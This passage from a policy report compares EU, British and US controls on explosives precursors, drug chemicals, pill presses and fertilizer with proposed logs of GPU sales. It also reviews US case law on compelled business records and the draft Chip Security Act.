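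Norway, which is outside the EU but adopts many of its market rules, has a ban under a 2015 regulation. EFTA's *Factsheet* lists the 2019 Regulation as still under scrutiny for adoption by Norway and its partners.

Great Britain has a similar system under the Poisons Act 1972. A member of the public needs a Home Office license to buy, import, possess or use a restricted precursor, and the seller checks the license against photo ID and records the sale on the license. Possession without a license is punishable by up to two years in prison. The same licensing system also covers certain poisons. As in the EU, the public can buy reportable substances without a license, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

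Changes in October 2023 brought the British rules closer to the EU's. Suppliers now have to ask business customers for identification, their trade and the intended use, and online marketplaces have reporting duties too. The main difference for a private buyer is that the Home Office decides every license application. A buyer it refuses can't apply to another British authority, whereas someone refused a license in one EU country might look for a seller in another.

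### What the EU learned from its earlier rules

The EU's decision to drop registration is relevant to GPU purchase logs. Under the 2013 rules, a country could let the public buy three restricted chemicals, within set concentrations, if the shop registered each sale. The European Commission concluded in 2018 that registration "does not deter or prevent criminals from acquiring explosives precursors." A buyer who planned to die in an attack, or to carry it out within days, had little reason to fear a record that police might read later.

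GPU smugglers, by contrast, want to stay in business, so a record that could identify them after a few months might discourage them.

The evidence behind the European Commission's conclusion is thin. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that accurate statistics, including the number of suspicious transactions, were rarely available. Much of the information about chemicals used in attacks was classified. The Commission surveyed 273 companies and associations and received 24 answers, few of them from retailers. It also had little information about costs. The evaluation therefore relied mostly on what officials and companies thought.

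Countries told the Commission that sellers were reporting more suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts after the 2013 rules. As with the lab discoveries under Australia's Project STOP, the increase could reflect better detection or a worse problem. The amount of restricted chemicals available to the public also fell, partly because many companies switched to substitutes.

Terrorist attacks with explosives became more frequent and deadlier after 2013, which shows that people could still get the chemicals. The rules did not necessarily fail, since attacks are rare and have many causes, and some might have been worse without the rules.

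Some countries did not inspect sellers systematically, and some companies did not check whether they were following the rules. One study found almost no restricted chemicals for sale at the large online retailers it examined, but it covered too few retailers to be representative. Even a representative study of what is for sale would not show whether sellers notice suspicious customers. Inspectors could measure this by sending test buyers who show some of the warning signs and counting how many the sellers report.

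Since February 2022, each EU country has had to send the Commission annual figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, license applications and inspections. The Regulation does not require countries to include the share of reports that helped police. Without that figure, a country where shops send in 1,000 pointless reports would seem to be doing better than one where they send 50 good ones. A GPU reporting law should require officials to record what happened to each report and, where possible, tell the seller. The Commission recommends this kind of feedback so that sellers can improve their detection methods.

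The European Commission had until February 2, 2026 to evaluate the Regulation and present a report. It held a public consultation from March 31 to June 23, 2025, and was still working on the evaluation that November. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 26, 2026, the Commission wrote that it was reviewing the Regulation but gave no results.

The review may lead to broader rules. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of its internal security strategy, the European Commission promises to extend them to "high-risk chemicals". According to the Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the consultation covered alternative precursors and how to control them. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, lists the new law as in preparation.

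Terrorists change their recipes, so a fixed list of chemicals becomes outdated. The Commission can add reportable substances through a faster procedure than passing a new law, and a country can act on its own if it sees a threat.

### Khalid Aldawsari: a supplier's report that worked

In early 2011, Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered a chemical from Carolina Biological Supply, a North Carolina company that mainly serves schools and laboratories. The chemical has many lawful uses but can also be an ingredient in an explosive. Aldawsari asked the company to send it to a freight firm, which would hold it for him.

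Both companies became suspicious. The freight firm returned the package and called the police, and the supplier reported the order to the FBI on February 1. When the supplier asked Aldawsari what the chemical was for, he falsely claimed to be connected with a university and said he wanted it for personal research off campus. He then canceled the order.

FBI agents investigated his other purchases, read his emails and secretly searched his apartment, where they found more chemicals, equipment and a journal about his plans for an attack. They arrested him on February 23, about three weeks after the supplier's report. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2012.

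A purchase log alone would probably not have produced this result. The quantity was small, and a list of names and amounts would not have shown that a private individual wanted a laboratory chemical delivered to a freight firm. Staff noticed the order because it was unlike those they usually received. A GPU distributor might similarly notice that a new customer with no data center wants servers sent to a freight forwarder.

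Carolina Biological reported the order, but a European supplier would have had no duty under the Regulation to do so, because the chemical is on neither of the lists that the EU adopted in 2019. This supports letting GPU sellers report anything that worries them, including sales of products below the legal threshold, and protecting them from lawsuits when they report in good faith.

However, Aldawsari had already bought two other ingredients in December 2010 without being stopped. At least some sellers either missed the danger or saw too little of his plan to suspect anything. The case shows that a report can prevent an attack, but not how often sellers miss such buyers, because misses usually become known only after an attack or by chance.

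### Anders Breivik: a name that nobody followed up

On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight of them with a bomb made largely from fertilizer. Norway's security service, the PST, had received his name months earlier on a list of a few dozen customers of a Polish chemical seller. Norwegian customs had compiled the list for Global Shield, an international project to monitor trade in explosives precursors. Breivik had paid the seller 120 kroner, about $20.

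The PST did not investigate Breivik before the attack, and its director later argued that such a small purchase gave it no reason to. But an official commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the PST could have become aware of him before the attack with better working methods and a broader focus. The commission found no grounds for saying that the PST could and should have prevented the attack.

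The customs list was closer to an extract from a purchase log than to a suspicious-transaction report. It showed the PST that Breivik had paid a chemical company, but no seller had met and questioned him and explained what seemed wrong. Officers would have had to look for a reason for suspicion behind every name themselves. An export-control office that received the names of everyone who had bought two RTX 5090s would have the same problem with far more names.

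Breivik did not receive his several tons of fertilizer until May 2011, when the PST already had the list. Officers who checked him once, found a $20 purchase and closed the file might still have missed the plot. They would have had a better chance of finding it if a later purchase had automatically triggered another check.

The fertilizer supplier had little reason to report Breivik's order. He had registered a farming business and rented a farm, and the order was normal for a farm. The questions that sellers in the EU must now ask might not have exposed him either. He could have shown genuine ID and a real business and stated a use that matched it, and the Regulation counts part-time farmers as professional users regardless of how much land they have.

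Aldawsari attracted attention because he had no business that explained his order, while Breivik had created one. GPU smugglers can do as Breivik did by setting up a company and renting space in a data center. A seller who asked about the intended use would get a reasonable answer, and might discover the deception only by visiting the data center after delivery to check whether the servers were still there.

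## Drug chemicals, pill presses and fertilizer: routine reports and buyer registration

European shops report a chemical sale only when something seems wrong, so officials learn nothing about the sales that looked normal. American rules on pill presses require a report of every sale. Congress went further for ammonium nitrate fertilizer and ordered a register of approved buyers, but the register has never started.

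### Wholesale drug chemicals and the threshold the DEA removed

The DEA keeps two lists of chemicals. List I chemicals, such as pseudoephedrine, are important for making an illegal drug, while List II chemicals may be used to make one. Companies that distribute List I chemicals must register with the DEA. For each "regulated transaction", the seller records both parties, the date, the chemical, the quantity and packaging, the method of delivery, and how the buyer proved their identity.

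Sellers keep most of these records and send the DEA only some of the information. Importers and exporters must notify the agency in advance. Sellers must report suspicious orders, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 1310.05 Reports* also requires them to report unusual losses and any proposed sale to a person the DEA has described to them.

For many listed chemicals, a sale counts as a regulated transaction only above a set quantity. The threshold for wholesale pseudoephedrine was 1 kilogram per customer per month until August 2010, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) cut it to zero. DEA's *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010) gives two reasons for the change.

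The first was that the DEA could not estimate how much pseudoephedrine the country needs each year while an unknown amount moved in transactions too small to report. The 2005 law that created the retail logs also required the agency to make that estimate and to set import and production quotas to match.

The second was a loophole that let someone who stayed just under the threshold get about 25 pounds a year from one supplier without a regulated transaction. At a conservative yield of 50%, that makes 12.5 pounds of methamphetamine, worth about $60,000 to $340,000 at the 2008 prices the DEA cites. A wholesaler could ship over 100 times a shopper's monthly limit without having to keep a record, even though the shopper had to sign for a box of cold tablets.

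Removing the threshold added little paperwork for the industry. The DEA expected 211 extra import and export forms a year, taking 55 hours in total, and thought ordinary invoices would already contain the information it wanted. Nobody objected to the change during the comment period. The DEA believed nearly all lawful wholesale orders were above 1 kilogram, so the threshold had mostly helped people trying to avoid a record.

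Nearly all lawful retail buyers of GPUs want one card. Whether a GPU log can have a quantity threshold depends on its purpose. A log meant to catch bulk diversion can ignore single sales. But if governments want to know how many chips exist, as Scher and Thiergart's proposal requires, exempting small sales leaves an unknown number of chips uncounted.

Importers of listed chemicals also have to tell the DEA which customer will receive the chemical next, and confirm the transfer afterwards. Under a similar rule for GPU exports, a company shipping servers to a Malaysian distributor would have to name the distributor's customer. The rule would cover one more of the handovers where Feldgoise says chips can be diverted.

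The 2010 rule also confirmed that wholesale records had to cover cold medicines that mix pseudoephedrine with other ingredients. Methamphetamine makers had repeatedly switched to whatever the law left out. After the government controlled one starting chemical in 1980, they moved to ephedrine powder. When a 1988 law covered the powder, they bought ephedrine tablets, and Congress closed that loophole in 1993. The DEA found traces of the mixed medicines' other ingredients in 78 of 145 methamphetamine samples, although some people in the industry believed these medicines were less useful for making the drug. A GPU rule that covered loose cards but not finished PCs would similarly encourage buyers to switch to PCs.

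### Every sale of a pill press

A pill press is more like a GPU than a box of tablets is, because it is a durable machine that can keep producing for years. It has lawful users, such as vitamin makers, but traffickers also use presses to turn fentanyl into counterfeit prescription pills.

DEA's *Regulated Machines (Tableting and Encapsulating)* covers machines that press powder into tablets or fill capsules. It includes manual equipment and sets no minimum output, so on a plain reading a cheap hand-operated capsule filler requires the same paperwork as a factory machine. The GPU export threshold avoids that problem because it depends on performance.

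Suppose Marta Lind, back in Ohio, wants to make vitamin tablets and orders an imported press from a dealer. These reports follow:

| Event | Who reports | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| The press is on its way to the US | Importer | File DEA Form 452 at least 15 days before arrival and wait for a transaction number |
| The press arrives | Importer | Report the details within 30 days |
| The importer sells it to the dealer | Importer | Tell the local DEA office when the dealer orders, then file Form 452 within 15 days of shipping |
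| The dealer sells it to Marta | Dealer | The same two reports again |

Marta has to prove who she is. According to DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer* (2026), an individual or a cash buyer must provide at least a signature, a driver's license and one other form of identification. The dealer keeps a record for two years. The form identifies both parties and gives the machine's make, model and serial number, "if any", according to LegalFix's *Section 1310.06*, a copy of the 2019 rule. It must also list any changes the seller has made to the machine's identifying information. A GPU form would need a similar question, because workshops in China have taken the chips off gaming cards and mounted them on new boards.

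The dealer's call to the DEA at the time of the order gives agents a chance to act before the press ships, but the dealer doesn't need the agency's permission to sell to Marta. Importers and exporters face stricter rules. They can't proceed until the DEA issues the transaction number, and they need its approval to complete a deal with anyone it has warned them about. *DEA Regulated Machines Disclaimer* (2026), a guide from the customs broker A.N. Deringer, explains when importers can instead declare that their product isn't a pill press. It warns that breaking the rules can lead to seizure.

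These reports give the DEA a central record of each sale in the chain from the importer to Marta. ATF has to reconstruct the same kind of chain for a gun by asking one company after another. Of the American systems described so far, pill-press reporting is the closest to the ledger of AI chip transfers that Sastry and colleagues propose.

The procedure would suit large server orders because one form can list several machines. A distributor selling 2,000 servers to one company could report them together. The procedure would be impractical for gaming cards, since a chain that sold 100,000 a year to separate customers would have to call the government about 270 times a day.

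### Used presses and online sales

If Marta later sells the press to a neighbor, she probably has to report the sale herself. The law covers "any individual" who distributes a machine, and the definition has no exemption for used machines or one-off sales. This goes further than the federal gun rules, which let her sell a pistol privately without any record. But few people selling a used capsule filler would think to call the DEA, and the agency has no easy way to find out about the sale.

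Online marketplaces can comply more easily. A 2024 copy of DEA's *Reports for Regulated Machines* links to a letter from Anne Milgram, then head of the agency, about e-commerce platforms that sell pill presses. In January 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had not met identification, record-keeping and reporting rules for thousands of presses and capsule fillers on its site. eBay denied the allegations. The department said that hundreds of people who bought presses on eBay had also bought molds, stamps or dies for making counterfeit pills.

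eBay's sales records showed that combination, which a form about the press alone would not have shown. A marketplace could similarly notice that someone buying used RTX 5090s was also buying server boards to mount them on.

Sellers still had to record and report sales of pill presses in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Persons required to keep records and file reports*. There is little evidence on how much this achieves. A fall in reported sales could mean that traffickers had stopped buying presses or that sellers had stopped filing reports. Gangs in Mexico also press many of the illicit pills, and reports from US dealers can't affect machines the gangs buy elsewhere.

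### The plan to register fertilizer buyers

In April 1995, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that contained 4,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, according to MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011). His accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought it from a Kansas farm cooperative in two equal lots, under a false name.

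Congress did not order controls on these sales until December 2007. It told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to register buyers and sellers and to check them against the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) proposed how this would work. If Marta bought a small farm and wanted 500 pounds of the fertilizer, she would go through these steps:

1. Marta applies online for a registration number. DHS checks her against the watchlist and generally has to answer within 72 hours.
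2. The number lasts five years. DHS keeps checking her during that time and can revoke it.
3. At the farm store, the seller looks at her photo ID and confirms through a website or call center that her number is valid.
4. If Marta sends someone else to collect the fertilizer, the seller checks that person's ID and confirms that Marta sent them. The person collecting doesn't have to register.
5. The seller keeps a record of the sale for two years and reports any theft or loss within a day of discovering it.

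The rules would apply to sales of at least 25 pounds, including mixtures containing at least 30% ammonium nitrate. DHS exempted the cold packs in first-aid kits because covering them could have affected more than six million people and organizations.

Checking ID would have made the Oklahoma City purchase harder, since Nichols would have needed a forged license to use a false name. The watchlist would probably not have stopped him, because neither he nor McVeigh was a known terrorism suspect. The repeated checks are a better idea, because they might reveal something new about a buyer who, like Breivik, looked harmless at first.

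Appeals could have been slow because DHS would have had 60 days, or longer for national security reasons, just to send a rejected farmer the documents behind its decision. It would have left out classified material. A farmer who applied in March could have missed the planting season without learning why DHS rejected the application.

A register of GPU buyers would save shops from judging each customer, because the clerk would only need to check that the buyer's registration number was valid. But GPU smugglers can get around a watchlist, which contains only names that officials already know, by recruiting people with clean records or setting up new companies. The fertilizer proposal also set no limit on how much a registered buyer could purchase. Without a limit or an alert for large totals, a GPU register would not flag a student who bought 50 cards.

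### What farm suppliers objected to

DHS received comments from 33 organizations and individuals on an early version of its ammonium nitrate rule in 2008. The fifteen that discussed registration all wanted it to be simple. Some thought everyone could register online, while others said that many farmers and dealers would have to buy a computer or travel to use one. Kentucky farm suppliers asked for several ways to register, including at the local offices that advise farmers, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Comments on Ammonium Nitrate ANPRM* (2009). Needing a computer to register would be a minor problem for people buying a $7,000 graphics card.

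Suppliers also doubted that they could report losses accurately. Ammonium nitrate spills from railcars and absorbs water from the air, so a 90-ton shipment can normally lose 200 to 500 pounds on the way, which is 8 to 20 times the quantity that would have triggered the rules. GPUs are far easier to count. If a distributor receives 99 cards from a shipment of 100, it can identify the missing one by its serial number.

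The Fertilizer Institute, the industry's main trade group, complained in 2011 that DHS had underestimated how many people would have to submit information. It said DHS had confused two kinds of product, "mixtures" and "blends", and might end up collecting reports on huge numbers of small sales among greenhouses, nurseries and their customers (Loughin, 2011, *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*). These businesses cared more about which products the rule covered than about the form itself. GPU sellers would similarly care whether a rule covered one model of gaming card or ten.

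DHS estimated the cost at $300 million to $1 billion over ten years. Other commenters expected sellers to pass it on and farmers to switch to other fertilizers, but disagreed about whether the substitutes were as good. Mining companies wanted an exemption because ATF already regulated their explosives. DHS was reluctant to exempt them completely, because ATF's rules mostly cover ammonium nitrate only after someone has mixed it with fuel.

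However, the fertilizer industry did not oppose registration itself. In Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015), Kathy Mathers of the Fertilizer Institute says the institute supported a federal rule because states had passed a patchwork of their own rules. She also disliked relying on sellers' "good sense" to spot a dangerous buyer. On its *Homeland Security* page, the Agricultural Retailers Association also asks for a "workable and practical" registration rule.

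### Why the program never started

DHS doesn't seem to have given one official reason for the delay, but the trouble with the threshold explains part of it. After reading the comments, DHS decided it needed better data on which products could become bombs, and in July 2012 it arranged for Sandia National Laboratories to run tests. DHS's *Notice of Availability of Redacted Ammonium Nitrate Security Program Technical Assessments Report* (2019) announced the results seven years later. Mixtures containing one pound of ammonium nitrate, the smallest amount tested, could explode, and so could some mixtures with concentrations well below the proposed 30% threshold.

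Keeping the 25-pound threshold would exempt quantities that DHS's own tests had shown to be dangerous, but lowering it would cover many more garden products and customers. Suppliers already thought the rules reached too far. The U.S. Code also requires DHS to consult farm officials and businesses so that the rules don't unduly burden farmers' access to the fertilizer.

By 2015, Bennie Thompson, the congressman who wrote the original bill, wanted DHS to rewrite the proposal because the market had changed. Senator Bob Casey wanted the department to finish it immediately. DHS said it was trying to balance safety against cost.

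CISA, the DHS agency now responsible for the program, still called it "proposed" in March 2025 (*Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*). The rule had been at the "Proposed Rule Stage" in August 2024, but in September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it under "Long-Term Actions", the category for rules that an agency doesn't expect to advance within a year. Congress ordered the register nearly 19 years ago, and no farmer has had to join it yet.

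The pseudoephedrine law moved much faster than the fertilizer law. Congress wrote the gram limits into the law in March 2006, and the DEA issued rules for shops that September. For fertilizer, Congress left DHS to set the most contentious number. A GPU law could avoid some of this delay by starting with the export threshold of 4,800 and letting BIS change it later.

In the meantime, sellers follow state laws and voluntary guidance. Most states regulate ammonium nitrate in some way, and many require sellers to keep sales records. Michigan retailers, for example, must keep them for at least two years, according to the state's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Requirements for Fertilizer Manufacturers, Distributors and Retailers*. Buyers can cross state lines to avoid stricter rules, as they did for pseudoephedrine.

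DHS had more success launching a separate program for sites that stored dangerous chemicals, but the program relied on owners to report their sites. In April 2013, a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. *Regulation of Fertilizers* (Shea, Schierow and Szymendera, 2013) reports that the company had told Texas and the Environmental Protection Agency that it had 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Holding one ton of the packaged fertilizer could bring a site under the DHS program, but the company had reportedly never contacted DHS.

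A chip registry that relied on data-center owners could miss a site in the same way, even if another agency knew about it. Officials could find some of the missing sites by comparing the registry with customs records and applications for large power connections.

### The National Academies' four options

While the fertilizer rule was delayed, DHS asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study chemicals used in home-made bombs. The resulting report was *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). According to Medical Xpress (2017), the committee found that a terrorist could probably buy enough material legally in shops. Recent attacks had often used far less material than the Oklahoma City bombing.

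This weakened the case for a register devoted to one fertilizer. Someone who needs a few pounds has many chemicals to choose from, and the committee favored strategies that covered several at once. It compared four approaches to sales to the general public:

- **A ban** would be the easiest for a clerk to apply, but hobbyists and other lawful users would lose the product.
- **Licensing** would let them keep buying it, at the cost of an application and an agency to judge it.
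- **A registry of purchases** would let almost everyone buy, but it would help mainly with investigations unless someone checked it before or soon after each sale.
- **Stronger versions of existing measures**, such as staff training and voluntary reporting, would cost the least and depend the most on sellers' cooperation.

The committee urged DHS to analyze specific rules in more detail first, rather than choosing one of these options itself. That caution is understandable, since nobody had good data on how many attacks each option would prevent, but it left DHS without a quick solution to its problem.

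A ban on selling the fastest gaming cards to the public would be hard to justify, because many people buy them lawfully and one diverted card does little damage. The other three options could be combined in a two-tier system like the EU's, with licenses required only for unusually large private orders.

### Canada and Australia

Canada introduced controls on ammonium nitrate in 2008, two years after police arrested a Toronto-area group that had tried to buy three tons of it for truck bombs. Undercover officers had arranged the sale and supplied a harmless substitute. The rules required sellers to enroll with the government, lock up their stock, check buyers' identification, record sales, and report thefts. Farmers didn't have to register or pass a watchlist check before buying.

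In 2004, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to restrict products with more than 45% ammonium nitrate to people with a license. Applicants had to show a legitimate need, store the product securely and pass a background check. Each state wrote its own rules, and in 2008 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, criticized the inconsistencies between them. Many farmers seem to have switched to other fertilizers instead of applying for a license.

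No one can tell how many attacks either system has prevented, because large fertilizer bombs were already so rare in both countries that several years, or even decades, without one could be due to luck. But both governments got their rules working while the US was still deciding which sales to cover.

Canada's approach was probably easier to launch because it began with sellers, and there are far fewer sellers than farmers. A government could likewise start by registering the shops and distributors that sell controlled GPUs. It would then know whom to ask when a serial number turned up abroad, and gamers would not have to apply for anything.

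## The law on compelling shops to record and disclose buyers

A government could require GPU sellers to record who bought each card, to hand over a particular record when an official asks, or to send it every record on a schedule. American courts readily accept duties to keep records. They also accept demands for particular records if the business can challenge the demand before a judge first, but they have reached different results on bulk reporting. European courts ask whether each measure is necessary and proportionate, which is harder to show the more data shops must give the state.

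### Keeping the record

In the United States, the main limit on such laws is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks and their customers used it to challenge the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that made banks identify customers and keep copies of checks. They argued that ordering a bank to store this information was itself a seizure. The Supreme Court disagreed, because each bank had been a party to the transactions and kept the copies itself, and the government could see them only through a subpoena (an order to produce documents) or other legal process.

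By the same reasoning, Congress could make the shop in Dayton write down Marta Lind's name and the serial number of her RTX 5090.

The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination matters more for registries of owners than for logs of buyers. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court accepted it as a defense for a man charged with possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, because the duty to register fell mainly on people who had already broken the law, and registering the gun amounted to a confession. A chip registry that ordered people to declare smuggled GPUs would have the same problem, which a log covering every buyer avoids.

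### Handing over one record

Marta would have little basis to object if the shop gave her entry to the police. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey still in Georgia used subpoenas to get a suspect's records from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep the records, but the Court held that this did not change the result.

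Congress can add protection that the Constitution doesn't provide. After *Miller*, it passed a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers whose records they seek and let them object. In 1988, it restricted police access to video rental records. GPU buyers would have no such protection unless the law creating the log included it.

A shop has stronger rights against disclosure than its customers do. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

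The procedure required by *Patel* places a fairly small burden on police. An officer can serve a subpoena without showing probable cause, and a judge gets involved only if the hotel objects. An officer who fears that the owner will alter the register can guard it until the hearing. A GPU law could use the same procedure for traces, since few shops would go to court to avoid naming the buyer of one card.

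### Could GPU shops be a closely regulated trade?

Officials can inspect some businesses without giving them this chance to object. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent inspected a New Mexico pawnshop that was licensed to sell guns and found two sawed-off rifles in a locked storeroom. The Supreme Court upheld the warrantless search, reasoning that anyone licensed in such a heavily regulated trade knows to expect inspections, and that inspections must be frequent and unannounced to work.

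The best precedent for adding GPU shops to this category is *New York v. Burger* (1987), about automobile junkyards. Used car parts are no more dangerous in themselves than graphics cards, but thieves used junkyards to dispose of stolen cars, and New York required the yards to register and record what they acquired. The government could argue that smugglers use electronics shops similarly, and that advanced chips matter more to national security than stolen cars do.

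*Patel* makes it hard to argue that GPU sellers are a closely regulated industry. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had ever treated that way: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Governments had regulated inns for centuries and Los Angeles required hotels to have licenses, but the majority left hotels out because ordinary business rules were not enough to qualify them and running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A shop needs no special license to sell an RTX 5090, and the harm that export controls aim to prevent happens abroad, after somebody else has broken the law.

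GPU retail therefore probably falls outside this exception to the Fourth Amendment today. Congress could strengthen the case for including it by licensing sellers of controlled chips, though a court might not let Congress create an exception simply by adding rules. The case would be stronger for distributors of data-center servers, which make few sales to ordinary consumers.

Even in a closely regulated trade, a warrantless inspection program must serve a substantial government interest, depend on surprise visits to be effective, and limit what inspectors can do. Congress has restricted inspections of gun dealers more tightly than *Biswell* requires, generally allowing ATF one routine inspection a year without a warrant. Inspecting a GPU log without a subpoena would save little time.

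### Phone location records and the 2026 ruling

The third-party doctrine has narrowed since *Miller*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The most recent ruling on records held by third parties is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Court decided on June 29, 2026.

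Police in Virginia had no suspect for a 2019 robbery at a credit union. They got a warrant requiring Google to hand over location data, without names at first, for every phone within 150 meters around the time of the crime. Google provided data for 19 devices. Police then obtained further data on nine of them and the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily.

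Six justices found that this was a search, five of them in an opinion by Elena Kagan, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The majority treated phone locations differently from bank records because locations reveal far more about a person's life, and because users don't really choose to share them, since using a phone produces them automatically. The US Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

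Neither reason fits an ordinary GPU log very well. An entry for one graphics card reveals little about Marta, and she knows she is giving her name to the clerk, so *Miller* probably still covers the log. Courts have continued to apply the doctrine to records that seem more personal. In 2025, Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches (Fallon, 2026).

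Courts might treat a larger system differently. The US Supreme Court was troubled that officials could choose any few hours from a database covering everyone's movements, so limiting the size of each request did little to protect privacy. A defendant could make a similar argument about a database of everything people buy at electronics shops. The argument would be weaker if the database covered only a few models of GPU.

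Tracking the card would be legally riskier than recording its sale. The majority relied partly on an older case, which held that police conducted a search when they used a beeper to learn whether an object was inside a home. If Marta's card regularly reported its location to the government from her bedroom, she could argue that this was the same kind of intrusion. Tracking a chip in a commercial data center would raise that concern much less.

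The case also shows how a company holding the data can limit a search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that officers first asked for more data on all 19 devices and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. In July 2025, Google moved these location records onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. A shop that holds its own GPU log can also question a broad request, but this check is lost if an agency has a copy it can search without asking anyone.

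### Sending every record

The Bank Secrecy Act also made banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court rejected the banks' objections to this duty, reasoning that businesses have no unlimited right to secrecy and that large cash dealings have a reasonable connection to crime. However, two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes were needed for the result, wrote separately that a much broader reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs.

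Three years later, the Court accepted a broader duty in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). For certain dangerous but lawful drugs, New York required a copy of every prescription, including the patient's name and address. The state received about 100,000 forms a month and put the data on a computer that it kept offline. It locked the forms in a vault, destroyed them after five years and made disclosure a crime. The Court upheld the system unanimously but warned about the threat to privacy from large government databases.

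New York had little evidence that the system worked. In its first 20 months, the data had helped with only two investigations of patients. The Court thought the state could try a reasonable experiment without first proving that it was necessary. That reasoning would help a government defend a GPU log if it had little evidence that the log worked.

*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) is the most helpful ruling for shops that oppose these laws. The city had ordered home-rental websites to send it monthly data on every host, including names, addresses and earnings, so it could find illegal rentals. A federal district judge blocked the law before it took effect. The judge considered it a search of the companies' own records, which they had commercial reasons to keep private, and found that demanding the whole customer database every month, without suspicion of any particular host, was probably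 unreasonable. The city later accepted a narrower reporting law.

*Airbnb* is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so it can't outweigh two Supreme Court decisions. But it can be reconciled with them, because the rules in *Shultz* and *Whalen* covered a type of transaction with a known link to crime, while New York City wanted data on nearly everyone who used the websites. Pill press rules are closer to those in *Shultz* and *Whalen*, because few people buy the presses and traffickers need them. A duty to report everyone who buys a graphics card would look more like the rental law.

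### Which statute could support a GPU log

The government also needs a law that authorizes it to require a log of GPU sales. The obvious candidate is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The Act covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use inside a foreign country. A U.S. shop's sale of a GPU is none of these if the GPU stays in the United States, even if the buyer is a foreign citizen.

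The Act still covers domestic sales in which the seller knowingly supplies an illegal exporter, and BIS can demand records when it investigates a possible violation. BIS could argue that it needs a log to enforce the export rules, since smuggled cards are often first bought domestically. A shop could reply that Congress gave the agency power over exports, not over every sale that might lead to one. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so BIS would run a considerable risk of losing in court.

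BIS has safer ways to get some of the same information. For example, it might grant Nvidia an export license only if the foreign distributors that receive the chips provide better records. That would cover the server trade without involving American shops.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a separate power to collect information about industries that matter to national defense. BIS uses it to require companies to answer surveys. In October 2023, President Biden relied on the Act to order companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

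A survey could ask distributors how many controlled GPUs they sold last year and who their largest customers were, but it would be poorly suited to keeping a permanent list of individual buyers. The Act requires officials to first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no agency already has adequate data. The survey power is meant for assessing industry rather than catching smugglers, and Congress has to keep renewing it. The 2018 renewal ran only until September 30, 2025.

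A new act of Congress would be the most secure legal basis for a retail log. Congress can regulate sales within one state when they affect a national market, and it has already passed detailed rules for pseudoephedrine sales. The act could specify the products, the retention period and the grounds for a search, instead of leaving a court to decide whether an older law implied them.

### The Chip Security Act

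The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, would not create a retail log. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a revised text to the annual defense bill.

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to assess possible "chip security mechanisms" and report to Congress. Within a year of the law taking effect, it would have to require one on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose among several kinds:

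- regular audits at the customer's site
- statements by a US company, or another entity Commerce trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- signals between the chip and a trusted server to check its location

The text of the Chip Security Act would not force the Commerce Department to require new hardware or a remote "kill switch". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

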